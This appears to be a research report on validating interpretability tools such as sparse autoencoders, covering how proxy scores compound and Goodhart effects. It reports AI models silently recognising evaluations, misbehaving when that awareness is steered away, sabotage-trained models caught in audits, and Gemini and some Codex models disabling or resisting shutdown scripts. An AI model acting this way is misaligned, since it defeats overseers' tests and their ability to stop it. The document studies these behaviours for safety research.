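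Success on planted behaviours is therefore a proxy for success on natural ones, and CHIVE gives a reason to doubt that it carries over. This evidence is inconclusive because the task changed along with the behaviours. CHIVE's predictor is given the behaviour and judges a proposed cause, whereas an auditor has to discover the behaviour, and a tool could help with one task but not the other. Giving the prediction task to agents studying planted behaviours would show whether the type of behaviour or the task explains the different results. The contrast is also less clear than it first seems, since SAEs gave little benefit on AuditBench's planted behaviours.

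Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A high score has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model could try the edit. They see failure here as a warning about cases that no experiment can easily settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected it was being tested. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. They tested only tools that read activations, and barred any that intervene on the model. They did not test the gradient methods that helped in Pando, although a gradient estimates the effect of changing an input, which is closer to what the predictor has to judge.

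### Results from audits of real models

Anthropic has used NLAs on its own models before release, and in one case this led to a confirmed cause of unexpected behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied, and before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

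NLAs also suggest that models recognise tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, the NLA's descriptions mentioned being in an evaluation in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said so in its responses. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also had such descriptions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tested. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, though it can't give the probability that a model believes it is in a test.

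Individual descriptions need checking because they often contain false details about the text the model has just read. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the NLA contributed to four of these case studies, including the switch to Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the cause that the NLA had pointed to was among the first three hypotheses in at least 6 of 10 tries. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Somebody also has to decide which guess to pursue, and the NLA gave the researchers a reason to look for mismatched languages in the training data. But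 nobody ran the same investigation without the NLA, so its uplift in these cases was never measured.

Developers also test their audits on planted behaviours before relying on them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that Anthropic developed for its assessment of Claude 4. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to pick them out from many suspicious transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the result covers the whole audit without isolating how much any interpretability tool helped.

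## How errors combine from one measure to the next

Most of the experiments so far tested one link of the chain, such as the link between legibility and steering. A team that picks an SAE by its reconstruction score and hopes it will help in an audit relies on several links at once. A simple statistical model can roughly estimate how well an early score predicts usefulness in the final task.

### Multiplying the links

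Suppose a set of SAEs varies in reconstruction $x$, legibility $y$ and practical use $z$, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $r_1$ is the correlation between $x$ and $y$, and $r_2$ the correlation between $y$ and $z$, then

$$y = r_1 x + \sqrt{1 - r_1^2}\; e_1, \qquad z = r_2\, y + \sqrt{1 - r_2^2}\; e_2,$$

where each error term $e$ holds whatever the previous measure does not predict. If reconstruction affects practical use only through legibility, $e_2$ has nothing to do with $x$. Substituting the first equation into the second then gives a correlation of $r_1 r_2$ between $x$ and $z$.

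Three links with correlations of 0.7 therefore give a correlation of $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$ between the first measure and the last. Each measure accounts for 49% of the variation in the next, but the first accounts for only 12% of the variation in the last. The full chain from training objective to practical use has four links, which would give a correlation of 0.24. Each link would need a correlation of about 0.84 to keep the correlation across all four at 0.5.

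### When the errors are related

Reconstruction might also affect practical use in ways that have nothing to do with legibility. Let $c$ be the correlation between the parts of $x$ and $z$ that $y$ does not account for. Then the correlation between the two ends is

$$r_{xz} = r_1 r_2 + c\,\sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}.$$

Since $c$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the result can lie anywhere in the range

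$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}.$$

With two links of 0.7, this is $0.49 \pm 0.51$, or −0.02 to 1, so two fairly strong links do not guarantee a positive correlation between the ends. *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves these bounds and shows that two equal links must each exceed about 0.707 to guarantee a positive correlation. Longer chains are worse because, if each correlation is treated as the cosine of an angle, the angles add up in the worst case. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of 45.6 degrees, so three such links can reach 137 degrees, a correlation of −0.73. Three equal links guarantee a positive correlation only if each exceeds about 0.87.

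The post also proves that the product $r_1 r_2$ is the average result for variables that are random apart from their two known correlations, so it is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else about how the measures are related.

Each link in a chain of measures can hold and the final result can still be bad, as a well-known case in medicine shows. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved the drug. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that this can happen because a treatment may affect survival directly, for example by being toxic, as well as through the measure doctors are watching.

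Sparsity in SAEs may work similarly. Sparser SAEs tend to be more legible, but in the 113-dataset probing study, SAEs with more active latents gave better concept detectors. A stronger sparsity penalty could therefore improve legibility while removing information that a detector needs.

### Picking the best of many designs

Researchers usually use a score to choose a winner. If quality and score are both normally distributed, the best of 100 designs scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its expected real quality is above average by only

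$$r \times 2.5 \text{ standard deviations},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and quality. With $r = 0.34$, the expected gain is 0.86 standard deviations, and there is about an 18% chance that the winner is worse than the average design. Statisticians call this gap between a winner's score and its real quality the winner's curse.

Testing more designs helps only a little. Going from 100 designs to 1,000 raises the expected gain from 0.86 to 1.11 standard deviations, because the best of 1,000 scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Keeping 100 designs and raising the correlation from 0.34 to 0.5 increases the gain to 1.25.

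The same model can be applied to the result on legibility and steering, where the more legible of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time, a Kendall correlation of 0.298. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of $\sin(0.298\,\pi/2) \approx 0.45$. Choosing the most legible of 100 SAEs would then improve steering by about 1.1 standard deviations, which is useful but less than half of what a perfect measure would give.

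Noise can also make one SAE look better than others that are equally good. In Chanin's audit, the score for sparse probing with one latent had a standard deviation of 0.009 when only the evaluation seed changed. With that much noise, the highest-ranked of 100 equally good SAEs would score about 0.02 above the average. Training each SAE from a different seed would add more noise.

Chanin also checked which of four similar SAE designs came out best in each of three training runs. For 9 of the 34 scores, every run had a different winner, compared with about 13 expected if the winners were random. For another nine scores, the same design won all three runs, which would happen by chance for only about two. Most of those nine were measures of reconstruction or of how well it preserves the model's predictions. The scores as a group therefore contain some real information, but a team that trains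 each design once can't tell whether its winner came out ahead by chance.

The scoring procedure can also make the wrong SAE look better. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the procedure are a major source of variation in automatic explanation scores. If two papers score their SAEs with different procedures, the difference between their scores may have little to do with the SAEs.

### One direct test against a chain of three

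Suppose a team can either run a noisy test of the practical task, which has a correlation of 0.5 with real usefulness, or rely on a chain of three links, each with a correlation of 0.75. The direct test is better, even though each link is stronger, because the chain's end-to-end correlation is $0.75^3 \approx 0.42$. If the team picks the top scorer of 100 designs, the expected gain in usefulness is 1.25 standard deviations with the direct test and 1.06 with the chain.

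If the direct test's errors are random, repeating the test widens its advantage over the chain. Averaging four independent runs would raise its correlation from 0.5 to 0.76. Repeating the chain's first measure reduces that measure's noise but leaves the errors in later links unchanged.

The main argument for the chain is that it takes less time than a direct test. A direct test at 0.5 run on about 36 designs matches the chain's result on 100, so the direct test is the better choice if it takes less than about 2.8 times as long per design. The real difference can be far larger. Wang and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to score the legibility of one Gemma-2-2B SAE and about 15 hours, more than 100 times as long, to measure its steering performance. With a gap that large, it makes sense to use the faster score to drop the worst designs and run the direct test only on the few that remain.

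### Why similar designs are harder to rank

A correlation also depends on how much the designs differ. Suppose a score equals real quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the designs, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}.$$

Across very different designs with $\sigma = 1$, the correlation is 0.71. Across variants of one design with $\sigma = 0.2$, it is 0.20, though the score is just as noisy. Statisticians call this range restriction. A researcher who validates a score on a mix of old and new SAE designs, then uses it to tune one of them, will trust it too much.

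Range restriction could explain why the metrics in Chanin's audit agreed fairly well on four very different SAEs (an average correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all on four similar ones (0.08). In this model, two equally noisy scores have a correlation of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + 1)$. Both figures fit if quality varied about three times as much among the very different SAEs as among the similar ones. Range restriction also happens along the chain. Once a team has discarded every SAE with poor reconstruction, the rest differ little in reconstruction, so reconstruction becomes a weaker guide to anything else.

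Among the best SAEs, the correlation between reconstruction and legibility can become negative. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that requiring latents to stand for single concepts can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and reconstruction, and can make it worse. A latent that mixes concepts which often occur together can reconstruct activations better than a latent for just one of them, as in SAEs whose L0 is too low. Reconstruction and legibility may rise together among poor SAEs, which have room to improve on both, but once an SAE is as good as its size and sparsity allow, better reconstruction may require more mixing.

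Mencattini and colleagues used this to derive conditions that any valid measure of mixing should satisfy, then tested common metrics against them on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly passed, and the automatic explanation score did worse than much simpler measures. However, the conditions describe the best possible SAEs, and trained SAEs may fall short.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In the selection model, optimising a score leaves its relationship with quality intact. Goodhart's law covers cases where optimisation breaks that relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four types:

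- **Regressional:** choosing a high score also selects for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** a very high score belongs to unusual conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the score in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades does not improve their learning.
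- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the score. In a story about colonial India, the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the types often occur together. They also discuss an "ignored intermediary", in which someone treats a link as direct when it passes through another variable that adds its own noise. Treating reconstruction as a direct measure of usefulness is an example.

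The table sorts the report's main cases of optimisation by the closest type.

| What was optimised | Closest type | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy benchmark score, by choosing among similar SAEs | Regressional | Little |
| Reconstruction, with L0 below the number of active features | Extremal | Nobody knows that number for a language model |
| The L1 penalty, by lengthening decoder directions | Causal | Little |
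| Sparsity, through feature absorption | Causal or extremal | Absorption also gets worse as SAEs get sparser |
| The effect of patching, through an unused layer | Causal or extremal | Researchers dispute whether it was a false discovery |
| A robot's reward, built from SAE latents | Unclear | Random choices did just as badly |
| Silence about a planted behaviour | Adversarial | Researchers planted the behaviour and trained the silence themselves |

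The extremal case has some support outside toy models. *MedSAE* (2025) studied SAEs on MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text. SAEs with a better combination of sparsity and reconstruction generally had latents more specific to one class of image. At very low L0s, the trend reversed and the latents became less specific.

Data alone may not settle the unclear cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models optimised against a learned reward, points out that causal and regressional effects look alike in its experiments. Suppose informative answers tend to be long. Optimising a reward that increases with length will then produce longer answers that are no better, and the curve of quality against reward will look as if the reward were just noisy.

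The distinction still matters because the types need different remedies. A researcher can correct for a regressional effect by expecting the winner to be worse than its score indicates, and can reduce it by averaging more runs. Neither helps with absorption, where every run has the same fault.

Many of the failures in earlier sections came from measures that were weak guides from the start. Nobody had optimised these measures, so the failures are not Goodhart effects, and less optimisation would not have improved the measures. Random networks got high explanation scores without any training on those scores. People felt they understood a simulated AI that they could hardly predict. Loss recovered made GPT-4's SAE look nearly perfect because of the reference point.

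### Where the simple model fails

The model uses a fixed number for each correlation, but measured correlations vary a lot. The correlation between legibility and steering was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among the least sparse. In Chanin's artificial data, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 as the features changed. Researchers therefore can't expect a meaningful result from multiplying published correlations from different models and sparsity levels.

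Under a normal distribution, choosing from more designs always helps a little as long as the correlation is positive, but this can fail under other distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between score and goal is very large. When large gaps are common enough, optimising the score harder can become useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

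Faults in a metric can produce large gaps like these. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to have little absorption because many of their latents were inactive. Suppose one of 100 designs has a fault that adds five standard deviations to its score. That design will score highest about 99% of the time, but its expected quality is only average. Choosing the top scorer then yields almost no expected gain, even if the score is reliable for the other 99 designs.

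Other departures from the model make it too pessimistic. Errors can cancel if they are related in the right way, so two links of 0.5 are compatible with a perfect correlation between the first and last measures. Multiplying also counts noise in a middle measure twice, once in each link. Suppose reconstruction has a correlation of 0.9 with real legibility, which has a correlation of 0.9 with usefulness, and the true correlation between reconstruction and usefulness is 0.81. If half the variation in the legibility score is noise, each measured correlation drops to 0.64 and their product is 0.40. The noise makes it harder to choose SAEs by their legibility score, but it doesn't weaken the connection between reconstruction and usefulness.

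The published cases may also over-represent failures, because a proxy that fails makes a more interesting paper than one that works, and researchers who suspect a problem are more likely to test for it. But people who introduce a new method have reasons to report the scores on which it does well. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, so the number of failures in this report is not an estimate of how often links fail.

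### Studies that measured more than one link

The cases show that single links can be weak, vary between settings or break under optimisation. The claim that losses compound along the whole chain is an inference from the model. Testing it requires taking several measures on the same SAEs, which a few studies have done at least in part.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained 32 SAE configurations on each of two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, using CT and MRI scans. They measured reconstruction, how consistently the images that activate a latent show the same organs, and how well the latents support anatomical classification. The most consistent configuration ranked 12th of 32 on classification for BiomedParse and 11th for DINOv3.

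Wesp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but BiomedParse's second and third most consistent configurations ranked 3rd and 6th in classification, while a configuration picked at random would rank about 16th or 17th on average. These few ranks suggest that consistency is a useful but imperfect guide to classification, at least near the top.

Reconstruction was a worse guide in the same study. SAEs on a BiomedParse model with random weights explained 59–92% of the variance, overlapping the trained model's range. Their classification AUROC was only 0.61–0.65, compared with 0.91 for the trained model's original activations. DINOv3's SAEs reconstructed less accurately than BiomedParse's but had more consistent latents.

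*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) skips the middle of the chain and compares early measures directly with performance on a practical task. It used 13 public SAEs for the same layer of a Gemma model to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Neither L0 nor unexplained variance consistently predicted which SAEs gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. The chain may be weak, or the SAEs may have been too similar to reveal a relationship (range restriction), since all 13 came from the same collection. The paper still predicts that extremely poor reconstruction would hurt performance.

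*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared common measures of reconstruction and interpretability for SAEs on image models. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 in absolute value, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory predicts.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined one way sparsity could harm legibility. They evaluated hundreds of SAEs and measured how much of the total activation on each input came from particular latents. In SAEs with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active supplied a median of 7.8% of the total, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Sparser SAEs generally relied more on a few dominant latents, and this held in 17 of 18 groups of GPT-2 SAEs. The dominant latents were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An SAE can therefore improve on L0 while more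 of its reconstruction comes from latents that are harder to interpret.

The 90-SAE study comes closest to a numerical test of the model because it reports three correlations on the same SAEs. Explained variance correlated at −0.41 with legibility and −0.20 with steering, and legibility correlated at 0.298 with steering. If these are all Kendall correlations and the scores are roughly normal, they correspond to Pearson correlations of −0.60, −0.31 and 0.45. Multiplying the correlation between explained variance and legibility by the one between legibility and steering gives $-0.60 \times 0.45 = -0.27$, close to the −0.31 between explained variance and steering.

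This agreement is encouraging for the product rule, but it is only one comparison with wide margins of error, and differences in L0 probably account for much of all three correlations. Researchers normally compare reconstruction at the same L0, where the first link could be quite different. Wang and colleagues also scored these SAEs on absorption, sparse probing, SCR and RAVEL, so their data could be used to test longer chains at a fixed L0 without training new SAEs.

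## Proposals for validating interpretability from end to end

Several years before SAEs, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed checking cheap measures of interpretability against expensive ones. They sorted tests into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the help of an explanation. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.
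- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output or saying what change to the input would alter it.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and a formal quantity such as sparsity stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally grounded tests, which use a formal quantity as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated that quantity. They also wanted researchers to find out which formal quantities predict success in which real applications. For this they imagined a large table with a row for each task, a column for each method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. Filling in even one cell would require a study in a real application.

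Few researchers ran such studies. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes application-grounded evaluation as rare in language research because it takes a long time and applies to only one use. L0 and loss recovered are functionally grounded metrics, and SAE researchers adopted them largely without this kind of validation.

The three levels assume that a person uses the explanation, which is no longer always true. The investigators in AuditBench are AI agents, but their task is much closer to a real audit than the task given to people who guess a model's next answer.

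### Starting from the practical task

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team published in December 2025, recommends choosing the practical task first. A research team picks a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. These goals mostly concern future models, so the team also picks a proxy task it can test on a current one. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task could be to find a goal planted in a current model. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the team that it had made progress towards the North Star.

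The team then tries the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail. Nanda's team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

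The approach came partly from the team's experience with SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had improved loss recovered at a given sparsity, but it could not say what a lower error meant unless the error was zero. It learned more from practical tasks such as its probing study.

*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (Marks, 2025) gives another reason to use practical tasks. Researchers usually invent a control, such as a random network, after a kind of claim has misled people, so new kinds of claims go unchecked for a while. A practical task can expose a false insight even if nobody has thought of the right control, because a method based on that insight should fail to beat good alternatives.

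Finding those alternatives is hard, as Marks's own work shows. Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT, a method for stopping a classifier from using gender when it predicts people's professions from their biographies. They compared it with the one reasonable baseline they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. SHIFT might still do better where no list of words covers the concept, but someone has to find such a task and show that it does.

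In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) blame incentives for the shortage of such tests. Journals and conferences accept papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

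### Steering against evaluation awareness

Google DeepMind's main example is an audit that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved on some alignment tests, but it often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers checked whether this awareness explained the good behaviour.

Researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent being in a test or a fictional situation. Ten were SAE latents. The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction on three tests.

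| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The control experiment steered away from ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen latents. On the first test, this reduced talk of testing less than steering away from the chosen latents did, and it produced no misaligned actions. Disturbing the model was therefore not enough to make it misbehave.

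Google DeepMind reports that steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. That figure comes from the most effective of the 14 directions, and most of the others gave 1–5% or nothing. The researchers had also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible. Even without this selection, 8 cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. So 8% is not a corrected estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic concluded more cautiously that the good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the second, so the newer model seems to have improved for other reasons too.

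The example also gives less support for simple methods than Google DeepMind suggests. Its post says that no method, including SAEs, beat a direction from a single pair of prompts. But Anthropic scaled the SAE and prompt-pair directions differently, so this was not a controlled comparison. In a separate set of longer audits, one SAE latent and one prompt-pair direction each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

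### When the task stops tracking the goal

Like any other proxy, a proxy task can diverge from its goal. Google DeepMind's post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without them. The post advises researchers to keep asking how their task could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task if it stops tracking the goal.

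This is good advice, but it doesn't specify who should check, how often, or what result would show that the task has failed. A team that has spent months on a task has little reason to look for its faults. I think this is the framework's main gap, because the framework depends on noticing the problem in time.

Anthropic's alignment tests had partly stopped measuring alignment, and the researchers had an unusually clear warning because the model's output often stated that it was in a test. They would have had much less evidence if the model had recognised the tests without stating it. The possibility of such silent recognition makes the financial-crime results harder to interpret. The model may behave well in those scenarios, or it may recognise them in a way that the 14 directions did not capture.

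The post comes closest to proposing a remedy when it describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the steering work, uses objective tasks. Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but not for guiding research. In the steering work, the team could safely optimise directions to suppress evaluation awareness, but optimising them for more misaligned behaviour would have ruined the measurement. Suppressing evaluation awareness also did not always increase misaligned behaviour, since several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone.

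Even an untouched final measure needs interpretation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes in a footnote that a direction for evaluation awareness might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case steering would create the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened. Anthropic also thinks it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

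### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on the GPT-4 SAE, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) days after Google DeepMind's post. In it, Gao defends the older ambition of understanding networks completely, and compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the programmer may hold a wrong assumption for a long time. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing inside a model in this way would matter most if the model were scheming, because its behaviour may look the same as an honest model's.

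Gao's second argument is that researchers have a better chance of predicting when a safety method will stop working on future models if they know why it works. They can't predict this just from the method passing today's tests.

Gao also thinks that this kind of research has good measures of progress, including causal scrubbing and replacing a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations, as in the attempt to rewrite part of Pythia. Existing methods score zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers use weaker versions and can make them stricter as methods improve. But stricter measures make results look less impressive, so Gao wants the field to reward rigour so that people still publish such results.

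As evidence of progress, Gao cites models trained to have few connections. Circuits in these models need about six neurons and attention channels, whereas the GPT-2 circuit for the task with two names uses 26 attention heads of 64 channels each. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the simpler circuits come from models built to be easy to interpret.

A commenter on the post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. They argued that answering a question about a model with certainty means showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, which requires knowing the whole network. They also asked what separates the ambitious approach from the pragmatic one if partial arguments are enough.

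Practical tests may also come too early for some research. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team replied in the post's appendix that this objection might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do because that work is more appealing. Neither side has data on how often curiosity-driven interpretability research later proves useful.

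Yogesh raises a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). The pragmatic approach judges research that looks inside models by the same practical score as prompting, even though such research takes more effort. A method that teaches researchers something about the model but scores worse than prompting will therefore lose support. Over time, the score determines which research continues, and nobody separately assesses what researchers learned.

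This is a risk for tasks such as steering, where prompting beat every other method on AxBench without revealing anything about how the model works. But a practical task can also test understanding. For example, Google DeepMind suggests asking researchers to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. In its view, a new method has to beat the baselines, whereas a new insight mainly needs to make a correct, nontrivial prediction. According to Marks's *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, standard machine learning is usually better for problems that show up clearly in behaviour. A fair test of interpretability should therefore use problems that don't.

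*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise: train an AI assistant on a task that requires understanding the model, such as predicting what an intervention will do. In one version, an encoder reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, which people can also read, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. But this makes the practical task a training objective, so the encoder and decoder might learn to use a concept in a way that doesn't match its label. To check for this, a team would need other tasks, such as having people answer the same questions from the list.

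### What each safeguard can detect

The experiments in this report use six main safeguards against a misleading measure. None covers every kind of failure.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baselines | Scores that stay high when there is no learned structure | Low | Faults that arise only in training, such as absorption |
| Known ground truth | Scores that favour the wrong features | Low to run, but someone has to design the data | Ways in which real models differ from the design |
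| Repeated seeds | Differences caused by chance | Multiplies the cost by the number of runs | Errors that every run shares |
| Held-out tasks | Methods tuned to the quirks of one test | New data and labels | Weaknesses that old and new tasks share |
| Planted behaviours | Tools that don't help an investigator | High, with model training and many audits | Differences between planted and natural behaviours |
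| Counterfactual prediction | Plausible explanations that predict nothing | Many model runs for each edited prompt | Whether the explanation describes the real mechanism |

If a team changes its method after seeing the results on held-out tasks, those tasks have become part of development, and the team needs new ones.

A test with a planted behaviour can also leak the answer. In Marks and colleagues' 2025 auditing game, investigators received a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the hidden objective. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes in a footnote that some of the successful approaches therefore amounted to an elaborate text search.

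Some benchmarks combine several safeguards. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues check both an agent's predictions and whether it identifies the fields in the planted rule. An agent that predicts well but names the wrong fields has found a pattern that happens to work on the test inputs.

Barez and colleagues recommend a standard protocol in which researchers define behavioural tests, choose baselines such as random directions and simple probes, and vary the seeds and settings. They then report five scores, for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, along with the cases where the method failed. This would make selective reporting harder, but the protocol has no step for checking whether the five scores predict success on the behavioural tests, so a team can't tell which scores to trust. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking for this check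 in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, where they require interpretability claims to be predictive as well as falsifiable and reproducible.

### Calibrating a cheap score against a costly test

Suppose a team wants to use an automatic explanation score to choose SAEs for audits. The test that takes more work is to run the audits and measure the percentage in which an agent using the SAE finds a planted behaviour. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation would work for other measures.

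The team should first check that the score responds to what it is supposed to measure. Before using its metric to rank methods, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) checks that the metric responds when the content of an explanation is destroyed, and that differences between methods come from the explanations rather than from the procedure that turns them into predictions. The team could shuffle the written descriptions among the latents, and if the score hardly drops, there is no point in continuing.

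Next, the team picks 60 SAEs from across the whole range of scores, including bad ones, and runs the costly test on all of them. Let $x$ be an SAE's explanation score, measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the average success rate is 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the correlation with $x$ is 0.5. The best-fitting line is then

$$\text{predicted success rate} = 40 + 5x,$$

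and individual SAEs typically miss it by about 8.7 points. With 60 SAEs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.28 to 0.67, so the team knows that the score is useful but not how useful.

Some of the scatter comes from sampling noise in the audits. If each success rate is based on 100 independent audits, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. Correcting for this noise raises the estimated correlation with the SAE's real success rate from 0.5 to about 0.57.

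The team now uses the explanation score to develop new SAEs and gets ten with $x = 2$. The line predicts a success rate of 50% for these. Allowing for the scatter of the ten SAEs and the uncertainty in the line, their average should fall between about 43% and 57%. Suppose their measured success rate averages 41%. The explanation score has then risen by two standard deviations, but the success rate has hardly changed.

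Ordinary noise in the score doesn't explain this, because the line was fitted to equally noisy scores and already allows for it. The new SAEs must differ from the old ones in some relevant way. For example, they may have more latents for single words, which are easy to describe but don't help in an audit. The team should look at the new latents to find the reason, then correct the score or stop using it.

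The team should not add the ten new SAEs to the original 60 and refit the line. That would reduce the slope from 5 to about 3.3, and the score would look only somewhat weaker, even though it has stopped working for the designs the team cares about.

A team can decide in advance when to repeat the end-to-end test, which would fill part of the gap in Google DeepMind's framework. It could repeat the test whenever someone changes the training objective, and whenever a new SAE scores higher than any in the calibration sample, since the fitted line has no data in that range. Each round should include a few randomly chosen SAEs as well as the top scorers, so that scores vary enough to show how they relate to the test results. The team should also hold back a second set of planted behaviours until the end, because by then it will have chosen SAEs partly for their success on the first set.

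If the slow test took 15 hours per SAE, as the steering test did in the 90-SAE study, calibrating on 60 SAEs would take 900 hours of computing. Running eight tests at a time would finish the work in less than five days. Each check on ten new SAEs would add 150 hours of computing.

The calibration only shows how well the proxy score predicts success on planted behaviours in current models. A team can also try its tools on natural behaviours, as CHIVE does, but it can't collect data on models that don't exist yet. For some goals, such as detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, Google DeepMind thinks it is usually best to wait until researchers have suitable models to study.
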